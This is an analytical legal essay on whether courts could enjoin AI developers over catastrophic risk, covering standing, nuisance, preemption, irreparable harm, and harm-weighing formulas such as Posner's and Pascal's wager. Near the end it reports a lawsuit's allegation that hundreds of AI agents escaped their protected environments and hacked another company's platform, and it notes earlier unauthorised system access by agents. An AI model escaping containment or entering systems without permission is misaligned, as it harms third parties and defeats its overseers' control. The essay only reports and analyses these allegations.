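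Legion claimed that its harm was immediate, irreparable and a threat to its survival. According to 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026), it argued that AI moves so fast that a company can never regain the lead it loses while a model is unavailable. An AI developer facing a halt could make the same argument with more at stake. The government cut off access to two frontier models in a day, while Florida has been waiting for a judge since September.

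### Standing and the diverted money

In the Large Hadron Collider appeal, the judges applied a federal rule and found that Wagner lacked standing because his fear was speculative. Florida and the four nonprofits sued in state courts, which can set their own rules about who may sue.

To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain of, a requirement that a 2004 ballot measure imposed on private plaintiffs. A future extinction cannot meet this requirement, so the groups claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten.

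California's highest court accepted a claim of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). A doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that this counted as a loss, provided that the association spent the time on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit.

A federal court would probably reject the same argument. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant does. But that decision may not help the companies much, because if they moved the case to federal court and then showed that the groups lacked standing there, the judge would normally have to send it back to state court in San Francisco.

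The companies' best answer is that a group doesn't divert money when it spends it on the work it exists to do. The Alliance for Secure AI will struggle to show that warning people about AI took it away from other work. Public Citizen, a general consumer group, has an easier case if its records show which projects it dropped. The companies can add that the groups spent this money because of existing models, while the order the groups want concerns future ones. That objection seems more useful as an argument about the scope of the order. Under the 2023 decision, at least one of the four will probably be able to stay in the case, which is usually enough for the case to continue.

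Plaintiffs have a much easier case when they can identify a particular person in danger. In April 2026 a woman told the same San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order affected one account, which OpenAI had already suspended. In March, in a decision posted by the Vermont courts, a judge refused an emergency order to a man who wanted to stop software updates that he said would end four AI "entities". He lacked standing because he based his motion mainly on their loss rather than his own.

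### Finding a law that the companies have broken

No statute specifically forbids a company from endangering humanity, so the plaintiffs have to fit the danger into existing legal claims. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so a plaintiff can use the statute to enforce that other law.

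The four nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Their allegations closely resemble California's statutory definition of a nuisance, which covers anything injurious to health or obstructing the free use of property. A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury that the rest of the public did not, and a danger to everyone is not such an injury. By borrowing the definition for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law instead, the nonprofits may be able to sue on the basis of their lost staff time.

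The companies could point to a 2021 decision in which Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The judges thought public nuisance law had stretched too far from its origins in blocked roads and polluted streams. They also noted that the company had no control over the pills once it sold them. That second reason does not apply well to a chatbot that runs on its maker's own computers. OpenAI can change or withdraw ChatGPT at any time, as it can any model it has not released for others to download.

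It is harder for the plaintiffs to show that a future model will be a nuisance. Both states' consumer statutes cover some future conduct. A California judge can enjoin a company that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and Florida can sue one that is likely to violate its Act. But a company does not propose to break a law merely by proposing to train a larger model. Courts have traditionally refused to stop a nuisance before it exists unless the harm is close to certain, or at least highly probable. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the closure of a chemical-waste site above an abandoned mine because the evidence showed that the ground would probably subside and release the chemicals.

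The AI plaintiffs can show that agents have already entered systems without permission, and they can reasonably predict that this will happen again. The companies will answer that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, as Walker and Lotz reported alongside Florida's motion. They will also say that a judge can simply order them to prevent unauthorised access. Under the ordinary nuisance rules, I think this second argument is their best, but only because the plaintiffs ask for much more than protection against break-ins.

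### Judging the claim by the size of the harm

The five companies can also argue that the legislature has already considered catastrophic risk from AI and chosen disclosure over prohibition. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Under *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted. The nonprofits can reply that lawmakers merely failed to forbid stronger models, which under *Cel-Tech* is not the same as permitting them. Even so, California judges sometimes decline claims under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a request to freeze an industry is an obvious candidate for refusal.

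Some of these claims also require the judge to weigh harms before she reaches the balance of hardships. Under the test Florida relies on, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In the design-defect count, the Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and lists extinction among the dangers. A judge who accepted that at full value would count the same enormous feared harm twice, first in finding the legal claim strong and again in finding that the balance of hardships favours Florida. She can avoid this by judging the legal claim on injuries that Florida can prove have already happened, which is mostly how Florida has pleaded it.

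### Federal law and free speech

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Mealey's reported that the federal judge who sent the Florida case back to state court found that "complete preemption" did not apply. That doctrine covers the few federal statutes that replace state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. Her finding settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in Highlands County.

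The defence is strongest on children's data, because COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its rules. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that a state claim against conduct that COPPA also prohibits is consistent with it. Congress has passed no comparable law on the development of new models. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a president cannot cancel a state's consumer-protection or nuisance law that way. The companies may also cite the export order that Legion challenged as proof that the federal government already regulates frontier models. But a developer could obey both that order and a state injunction, so it is hard to see a conflict.

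OpenAI has a better argument about geography. Florida argues that the court has power over the company because people in Florida use ChatGPT. That supports an order about the chatbot, but gives less support to an order about research in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Florida can reply that a model trained elsewhere will reach its residents within weeks of release. A judge might restrict the release in Florida for that reason but still hesitate to restrict the training. The San Francisco plaintiffs largely avoid the problem because most of the companies they sued are based in California.

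The companies will probably also invoke the First Amendment. They can argue that software is expression, that a chatbot's answers are speech, and that an order against future models blocks speech before it occurs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech, but upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could treat an order about training the same way. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

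The First Amendment defence is stronger against Florida's smaller requests than against its largest one. An order barring ChatGPT from using the first person would dictate its wording, and one barring all minors from using ChatGPT would cut them off from a great deal of harmless information. OpenAI has no comparable right to mislead customers about safety, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

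### Why a state stands better

A state attorney general avoids most standing problems. Florida's consumer statute lets the attorney general's office sue in the public interest, and its nuisance statute lets the office sue in the name of the state, so Florida does not have to show that it lost staff time or suffered a special injury. The office could also use subpoenas to investigate before it sued, which matters when the defendant holds nearly all the evidence about its own models.

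The state has advantages at the injunction stage too. Florida appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government asks for an injunction to enforce its police power, its general authority to protect health and safety. Under the nuisance statute, a judge may grant a temporary injunction without a bond if the state offers proper proof. In California, Bird's rule for government plaintiffs also covers the comparison of harms. California's attorney general could invoke it in a suit under the Unfair Competition Law, but the four nonprofits could not.

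These presumptions are narrower than they may seem. A legislature that authorises injunctions against a practice has already decided that the practice is harmful, so the judge need not. Florida's legislature has decided this about deceptive trade practices but not about training new AI models, and a judge should not presume that training is harmful merely because the same defendant may have misled parents about a chatbot. OpenAI should ask the judge to apply any presumption separately to each part of the order. Florida would then probably keep the presumption for children's data and false claims about safety, but would have to prove that new models are dangerous.

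### Likelihood of success

Elon Musk, Shivon Zilis and Musk's company xAI asked for a preliminary injunction against various OpenAI business activities that they said broke antitrust and state law. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in early 2025, in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. The dispute was about how OpenAI did business, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a claim about catastrophe.

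Florida's main difficulty is that its best claims do not support its biggest request, an order to stop new models. If OpenAI collected young children's data unlawfully, the natural remedy is to stop the collection. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction should give the same kind of relief that the plaintiff could get at the end of the case. Florida's complaint does not ask the court to stop new models, except through a general request for any further relief the court thinks appropriate. Florida can argue that it accused OpenAI of inadequate safety testing from the start and that independent guardrails would fix this, but amending the complaint would be safer.

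Suppose the Highlands County judge thinks Florida has an 80 percent chance of winning on children's data and a 15 percent chance of showing that new models would break Florida law. She can grant the part of the order that covers children's data, but she should refuse the part that covers new models, because 15 percent is not a substantial likelihood of success. She would then not have to weigh extinction against the harm from delay.

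A San Francisco judge who also put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 15 percent could not as easily end the analysis there. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), the California Supreme Court required only "some possibility" that the plaintiff will win. A very large interim harm could make up for a claim this weak, so the judge would have to decide how much weight to give the end of humanity. The nonprofits have sued in California, where the size of the harm can help them most, but they have not yet asked for a preliminary injunction, which would require a judge to weigh that harm.

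## Deciding whether a feared catastrophe counts as irreparable harm

A plaintiff with a plausible legal claim must usually also show irreparable harm, and under the federal test that harm must be likely. Extinction would be irreparable because nobody would be left to compensate. Judges also readily treat a single death as irreparable.

### Catastrophes that nobody could pay for

A catastrophe that kills no one is harder to classify as irreparable, because damages can ordinarily repair a loss of money. Suppose an AI system disables a payment network and costs businesses $500 billion. Accountants could count the losses, but the developer might be unable to pay them. In *Brenntag International Chemicals v. Bank of India* (1999), the Second Circuit accepted that a loss of money can be irreparable if the party who would owe damages is insolvent.

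Anthropic has supplied some evidence on this point in the risk disclosures it must make to investors because it plans to sell shares to the public. In the 10 November 2026 version of its filing, it warned about the "scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs, Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover such harm. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reported that an October version had already warned that the company's own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

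Insurance did not fully pay for even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic could cover a loss of that size itself, since it has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Mowshowitz also counted roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, so the victims of a disaster might have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for the remaining money.

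The filing is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Companies list remote dangers in these documents partly to protect themselves against shareholder suits. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that the company presents this as a possible outcome. A plaintiff who has to prove that harm is likely needs more evidence than the filing.

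### A 10 percent chance of mass death

The Supreme Court did not say in *Winter* how probable a "likely" harm must be. In *Reilly v. City of Harrisburg* (2017), the Third Circuit required a plaintiff to show that irreparable harm was more likely than not, though it held that the plaintiff's chance of winning the case could be below 50 percent.

Suppose a judge who follows this rule has two motions to decide. In the first, a small brewery has a 60 percent chance of losing its main contract before trial, along with goodwill that nobody could price. In the second, the plaintiffs have proved that a machine has a 10 percent chance of killing a million people before trial, which is an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. Only the brewery satisfies the requirement, and that would still be true if the machine threatened all eight billion people alive.

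A judge who finds that the harm is not irreparable, or not likely, never reaches the balance of hardships, so the size of the claimed loss plays no part in her decision. This is the opposite of swamping, in which one side's claimed loss is so large that it decides the comparison at almost any probability.

Some people who build AI have given estimates in this range. One Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The San Francisco complaint cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. A judge who fully accepted either figure would still have to refuse the order under the strict rule. The chance of disaster before trial is presumably even lower, since neither estimate is limited to that period.

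The strict rule also produces different results depending on whom the plaintiff sues. Suppose seven companies each run a project with an independent 10 percent chance of causing mass death. A plaintiff who sues one of them fails. If he sues all seven together, he satisfies the requirement even though the projects are no more dangerous, because the chance that at least one causes mass death is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent.

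A plaintiff could also rely on a smaller harm that is likely. Florida might prove that ChatGPT will probably contribute to a child's serious injury before trial, and then raise extinction when the judge considers the public interest. A judge who applies the strict rule should not allow this, because the likelihood requirement screens out very little if she also weighs harms that the plaintiff has not shown to be likely.

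### Asbestos in Lake Superior

Some courts have considered the probability and severity of harm together when deciding whether something is dangerous. From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore on the Minnesota shore of Lake Superior, and it eventually discharged about 67,000 tons of waste into the lake each day. The federal government sued in 1972, and several states joined the suit. In 1973 the plaintiffs began to argue that the waste contained asbestos-like fibres, and that people were breathing them near the plant and drinking them in Duluth.

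The trial judge, Miles Lord, combined the hearing on a preliminary injunction with the trial itself and heard more than 100 witnesses over nine months. He could not trace any existing disease to the waste, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), but he thought its quantity and resemblance to asbestos justified an injunction. In April 1974 he ordered the discharges to stop immediately, which closed the plant. The Eighth Circuit suspended his order two days later. Its June decision in *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974) extended the suspension on condition that the company take prompt steps to end the pollution.

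Scientists knew that inhaling asbestos could cause cancer, but they did not know whether swallowing it could. Experts working for the court therefore looked for fibres in the bodies of people who had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years and had recently died. They found virtually none that could have come from the plant. Before the results, the plaintiffs' main medical witness had said such a finding would persuade him there was no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued the samples were too small to prove anything. The appeal judges agreed that the study was not conclusive but treated it as strong evidence that there was no emergency.

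Judge Bright (1975), writing for the full Eighth Circuit in the appeal, *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, acknowledged that harm to health was not "more likely than not". But he held that the risk justified an injunction because it rested on a reasonable medical theory and could have serious consequences. He refused to close the plant immediately. It employed more than 3,000 people, and the company had offered to spend $243 million to put its waste on land and filter its air emissions. The court gave the company a reasonable time to convert, or a year to wind down if it and Minnesota could not agree on a site. The company had to start reducing its air emissions promptly, because the evidence about breathing the fibres was stronger.

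Bright relied on statutes to find that the company had broken the law. The federal water statute covered pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", which he read to include potential harm. The company had also violated Minnesota's air rules, and a state statute made that a public nuisance. He used the court's equitable power, its traditional discretion over injunctions, to decide what the company had to do and how quickly.

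Both sides in an AI suit can therefore cite the case. Plaintiffs can use it to show that a harm that is less likely than not may justify an injunction. Defendants can reply that the same court refused an immediate shutdown twice, once while the appeal was pending and again when it decided the case.

### Leaded petrol and buried chemicals

Bright borrowed much of his reasoning from a dissent by Judge J. Skelly Wright in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a statute covering fuels whose emissions "will endanger" public health to order refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. In January 1975 a panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected the rule, reasoning that past harm was the best proof of future harm.

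The full court upheld the rule in March 1976, by five votes to four, with Wright now writing for the majority. He held that the public may be endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as by a greater risk of a lesser harm, so no single level of probability could define danger. He was interpreting a statute and reviewing an agency's decision, not deciding whether to issue an injunction. The case supports this understanding of danger, but it does not show that a judge may apply it without a statute or an agency's finding.

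In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc.* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an injunction under ordinary nuisance law that closed the waste site above the abandoned mine and required the company to dig up what it had buried. The court agreed with the company that the harm had to be highly probable, but found that the evidence from a 104-day trial met that standard. For example, a mining expert had dug a trench across cracks in a nearby field and poured green dye into a fracture about ten feet away. The dye reached the trench within 25 minutes, which showed how liquids might escape through the ground.

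In *Wilsonville*, only Justice Howard Ryan, in a separate concurrence, thought that a severe harm should require a lower probability. Otherwise, he wrote, someone engaged in an extremely hazardous activity could continue until he had "driven an entire community to the brink of certain disaster". The other judges agreed on a demanding test, which an AI plaintiff who showed a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would probably fail.

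### Whether *Winter* rules out harm from exposure to risk

A defendant in federal court will reply that all three cases are older than *Winter*, in which the Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough. *Winter* does not change how those courts interpreted "endanger", because it concerns what a plaintiff must show to get an order before trial, not what a statute prohibits. But a judge who finds that a company has probably violated a statute against endangerment must still decide whether irreparable harm is likely.

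Some justices, writing outside the majority, have favored giving judges more flexibility. In a dissent in *Winter*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Provisional Relief*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the legal claim was very strong, and she did not think the Court had ended that practice. In *Starbucks Corporation v. McKinney*, Jackson (2024) quoted an older decision for the point that when Congress asks a court to enforce a prohibition, it expects relief "in light of the statutory purposes". Under that approach, a statute meant to prevent danger might justify an order at a lower probability of harm.

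Plaintiffs may do better to argue that exposure to a serious risk is itself the harm. People near the Reserve plant were certainly breathing fibres, although nobody could predict who would fall ill. Courts have accepted similar arguments in other contexts:

- In *Helling v. McKinney* (1993), a prisoner's cellmate smoked five packs of cigarettes a day. The Supreme Court held that the prisoner could seek an injunction over an unreasonable risk to his future health, even though he was not yet ill.
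- In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), a man objected to the sale of meat from cattle too sick to walk, because he feared mad cow disease. The Second Circuit held that exposure to a sufficiently serious health risk could count as an injury and let him sue.
- In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), five states asked for an order to keep invasive carp out of the Great Lakes. The Seventh Circuit thought a "non-trivial chance" of an invasion amounted to a good likelihood of harm. It still refused the injunction, partly because government agencies were already working to stop the fish.

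The carp case is the most useful to an AI plaintiff because it was decided after *Winter* and applied the preliminary injunction test. *Helling* concerned a prisoner's constitutional rights, and *Baur* decided only whether the plaintiff could sue.

This argument needs a limit, because a plaintiff can describe any possible harm as certain exposure to a risk. The environmental groups in *Winter* could have said that whales were certain to face some risk from sonar. If that were enough, the requirement that harm be likely would have no effect. *Reserve Mining* suggests a workable limit. Experts had measured the fibres in the air and knew that inhaling asbestos caused cancer in people, so the main uncertainty was how much exposure was dangerous. A judge could similarly require proof that a known hazard exists and that people will probably be exposed to it before trial. She could then consider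 how severe the harm might be when deciding whether the exposure is serious.

The San Francisco plaintiffs have some evidence of this kind. They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. If true, the allegation shows that a company can lose control of its systems, but not that those systems could kill people on a large scale. The plaintiffs would need further evidence to show that, such as the companies' own tests of whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon.

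### The case for a strict rule

The strict rule has advantages. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which often represents property owners, defends it in *Lower courts make rare remedies run-of-the-mill in environmental litigation*, criticising a trial judge who, in its view, had accepted a mere possibility of harm. A company can plan more easily if it knows that a court will not halt its work over an improbable danger. The rule also protects defendants against invented fears. A plaintiff can easily allege a billion deaths, but usually needs evidence to show a higher probability. If alleging a larger harm always reduced the probability a plaintiff had to show, those with the weakest evidence would have the most reason to allege an extreme catastrophe.

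In practice the rule is less predictable than its defenders suggest, because courts disagree about what "likely" means. The Third Circuit requires better than even odds, while the Seventh Circuit accepted a non-trivial chance in the carp case. The rule also excludes some well-founded fears. An engineer might inspect a dam and find, from good data, a 10 percent chance that it will collapse this winter and drown a town. Under the strict rule, her evidence would fail, and so would a story about an atto-quasar. The German court's requirement of a coherent causal account would exclude the quasar story but not the engineer's evidence.

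### California and Florida

A California judge can take the size of a feared harm into account more easily. She considers how likely the harm is when she compares the interim harm to each side, so she does not have to reject a claim of a 10 percent chance of mass death at the outset. The plaintiff still needs evidence. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), the California Court of Appeal refused to base an injunction on "fears about something that may happen in the future". That case concerned whether the defendants intended to do what the plaintiffs feared. AI companies openly plan to build stronger models, so the dispute in San Francisco would be about what those models might do.

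Florida's appeal courts have used much stricter language. In *Jacksonville Electric Authority v. Beemik Builders* (1986), one wrote that a court will never find an injury irreparable if it is "doubtful, eventual or contingent". A catastrophe caused by a model that nobody has trained yet is arguably all three. The presumption of irreparable harm that may help the state elsewhere should not apply to its request about new models. If the judge in Highlands County applies the 1986 standard to that request, she can refuse it without considering how many people might die.

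## Weighing the harms, and where the arithmetic fails

Once a plaintiff has shown irreparable harm, the judge has to compare the two sides' losses. Judges usually do this in words, but a law professor and a federal judge expressed the comparison as multiplication, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong when one of the losses is human extinction.

### Leubsdorf's aim and Posner's formula

John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that a judge who rules before trial should minimise "the probable irreparable loss of rights caused by errors incident to hasty decision". Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, retells his main example. A man on welfare claims another $20 a month, which he could turn into $32 worth of food by buying in bulk. Trial is five months away, so he would lose $160 if the judge wrongly refused to order the payments until then, and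 the welfare agency would lose $100 if the judge wrongly ordered them. Neither could get the money back later. The man has a 40 percent chance of winning. Leubsdorf would grant the order, because refusing it risks 40 percent of $160, or $64, while granting it risks 60 percent of $100, or $60.

Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote this method as algebra. A struggling maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and the distributor had won an order that kept the contract alive until trial. Posner upheld the order for the Seventh Circuit. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction, he wrote, only if

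P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge adds any harm that refusing would cause outsiders to Hp, and any harm that granting would cause them to Hd. The judge in the theatre case did the same calculation.

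Posner said he was not creating a new legal standard and did not want to put judges in a "quantitative straitjacket". He did not put numbers into the formula himself. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and he concluded only that the threatened harm seemed substantial. Judge Swygert objected in dissent that nobody had explained how to measure any of the three quantities.

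Mullenix thought that whoever chose the inputs could control the result. She reworked the welfare example by valuing the man's extra money at $20 a month instead of $32, which made the stakes equal, so the judge would have to refuse the order. Her revision is doubtful, because the man would get $32 worth of food at the prices he normally pays. But she was right that a small change in an input can reverse the answer. Leubsdorf's *Preliminary Injunctions* (2007) still defended the approach, in response to a proposal to give the order to any plaintiff who has some legal claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. Under that proposal, four nonprofits seeking an order against Google and Meta would need a bond they could hardly afford.

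### How much risk the order removes

P is the chance that the plaintiff wins the lawsuit, which is different from the chance of a catastrophe. A judge could be 90 percent sure a company broke the law and still think the chance of catastrophe is one in a million.

In the theatre case, the building would certainly fall without an order and certainly stand with one, so the judge could enter its full value as the harm. A feared catastrophe might not happen even if she refuses the order, and it might happen even if she grants it. She therefore needs a second number, the interim risk reduction, which is how much the order itself would lower the chance of catastrophe. If r is that reduction and L is the loss, the plaintiff's harm is r × L, and the test becomes

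P × r × L > (1 − P) × Hd

Suppose a dam has a 10 percent chance of collapsing this winter and killing 1,000 people, and an order to lower the water would cut that chance to 4 percent. The order prevents 60 expected deaths. The plaintiff's lawyer will probably say 100, which is the number of expected deaths without the order.

The two probabilities can depend on the same fact. Suppose the plaintiff wins only if the defendant's machine is dangerous, and the judge thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is. If it is dangerous, the order would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points. Accounting for the chance that it isn't, the expected reduction is 0.25 points. If she then multiplies 0.25 by a 20 percent chance of winning, she counts the same doubt twice. She should estimate r on the assumption that the plaintiff is right about the law and the facts needed to win. The problem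 doesn't arise if the legal claim is unrelated to the danger, as with a claim about children's data.

### Infinite losses

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should bet on God's existence. If the reward for a correct bet is infinite, even a tiny chance of it is worth more than anything finite the person gives up. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, call this the "swamping effect" of infinity.

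A plaintiff who says that the loss of humanity would be an infinite harm is making the argument of Pascal's wager. Johnson tested this argument on the Large Hadron Collider, using the physicists' assurance that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". If those words mean a probability of exactly zero, the expected harm is zero, but if they mean one in a trillion, it is infinite. The physicists could accept either reading, yet the first supports refusing the order and the second supports granting it, whatever harm the order itself would cause.

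If extinction counts as an infinite harm, the judge also cannot compare remedies. Hájek and Jackson point out that a person who lets a coin toss decide whether to bet on God has the same infinite expected reward as one who simply bets, and so does a person who bets only if they win a lottery with a million tickets. Similarly, a judge could not prefer a complete halt to an order that the company hire one more safety engineer if the engineer had some chance of preventing extinction, because both orders would have infinite expected value.

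The calculation gives no answer if the defendant also claims an infinite loss. An AI company could tell the judge that humanity will need advanced AI to survive some future plague, so a halt might cause extinction. With infinite losses on both sides, no amount of evidence about the company's costs would help the judge. Pascal's critics made a similar point, which philosophers call the many-gods objection and The Philosophers' Magazine traces to Diderot. If Pascal's God can offer an infinite reward, so can other gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* discusses the possibility that one of them might punish people who bet on Pascal's God.

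She could try to avoid this by comparing only the probabilities. Most people would prefer a 90 percent chance of an infinite reward to a 10 percent chance of it, so she might choose whichever course makes extinction less likely. This gives an answer even when both sides claim infinite losses. But ordinary losses would matter only if the probabilities were exactly equal, and she would have to close an entire industry even if that lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion.

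### When the plaintiff chooses the number

A plaintiff can also get this result with finite numbers. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over, but Pascal finds the larger promises harder to believe and refuses. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is almost 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

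The mugger wins because he names the reward after Pascal has named the probability. A plaintiff can do the same if there is no agreed upper limit on the loss. Johnson multiplied $129,000 for a year of human life by six billion people and by the five billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and got $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴). Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that loss is an expected loss of almost $4 trillion. If that didn't persuade the judge, the plaintiff could raise the figure by counting people who might one day live on other planets.

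A plaintiff's argument about harm to future generations is harder to dismiss than the mugger's because it doesn't depend on magic powers. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) restates the mugger's argument using plausible claims about humanity's long-term future. Philosophers disagree about how to respond. Hájek and Jackson report one suggestion, that for every mugger there may be another who would pay just as much if Pascal kept his wallet, so the two promises cancel. This works for two strangers, but the parties to a lawsuit rarely have equally good evidence. Hájek and Jackson conclude that philosophers run into trouble whether they accept or reject the rule that a big enough prize can justify a bet at any odds, but a judge has to decide the case before they settle the question.

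An expert can honestly estimate an unlimited expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) studied disasters for which there is little past evidence. When researchers do not know how widely outcomes can vary, the probabilities they assign to extreme outcomes fall slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

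Suppose the chance of losing $1 billion is one in 1,000, the chance of losing $10 billion is one in 10,000, and each further tenfold increase in the loss makes it ten times less likely. Each possible loss then adds $1 million to the expected total, so the total has no limit if the list of losses never ends. If each tenfold increase instead made the loss a hundred times less likely, the total would never exceed about $1.1 million.

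Weitzman showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite if tails are fat and a person's welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He called this result the dismal theorem. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in a 2011 symposium that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and people place an unlimited value on avoiding ruin. In those cases, society ought to spend nearly everything it has to avoid a minute chance of ruin. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

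Nordhaus's reply is more useful to a judge, because a judge can set an upper limit on the loss. If the list in the example stops at $10¹⁷, roughly the value of everyone now alive at the official US value per life, the expected loss is $9 million. Weitzman's basic warning still applies, because someone has to choose that limit and it can't be derived from the evidence. An expert who testifies to an expected loss should therefore have to say where the list stops and how much the expected loss would change if it stopped earlier.

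### Putting a price on everyone now alive

American agencies already put a price on preventing deaths. The Department of Transportation uses about $13.7 million per life, in 2024 dollars, based on how much money people will give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At this price, the lives of the roughly 8.2 billion people on Earth come to about $112,000 trillion.

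With that limit, a plaintiff who fears extinction can lose. Suppose an order against the collider would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, preventing an expected loss of about $112 million. That is about six weeks of CERN's 2008 budget, which was more than $900 million. If a year's delay costs $900 million and the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, the judge should refuse the order.

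Under the same assumptions, the judge should grant the order if it would lower the chance of extinction by more than about one in 125 million. That margin is narrow for someone choosing between such tiny numbers. At one in 100,000, the upper bound that the Brookhaven reviewers eventually gave for the earlier accelerator, the expected loss would be about $1.1 trillion. Putting a finite dollar value on extinction makes the evidence matter again, but the judge still has to estimate how small the risk is.

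Posner made a similar calculation about the Brookhaven accelerator in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, where he was asking whether the government should shut it down, not whether a court should. As Johnson describes it, Posner valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future generations. That made extinction a loss of $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting over time. He assumed a one-in-10-million chance of disaster in each of ten years:

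- The benefits of the research, discounted, came to $2.1 billion.
- Building and running the machine cost $1.7 billion.
- The expected loss from extinction was $500 million.

The machine therefore had a net value of minus $100 million, and Posner suggested that the experiment might not be worth running. He admitted that he had "plucked" his figure for yearly benefits "out of the air". Johnson used yearly benefits of $350 million instead of $250 million, valued each life at $35,000, and found a gain of $1.1 billion. He appears to have left out Posner's doubling. With it, the gain is about $950 million, so Johnson's figures still turn a net loss into a large gain.

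The two scholars also disagreed about the dollar value of a life. Studies of dangerous jobs at the time suggested about $5 million. Posner used $50,000 because he thought people would demand disproportionately little money to accept an extremely small risk. Johnson answered that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, and that people who ignore tiny risks are simply irrational. Johnson has the better argument for a court, because if 100 million people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk, about 100 of them will still die.

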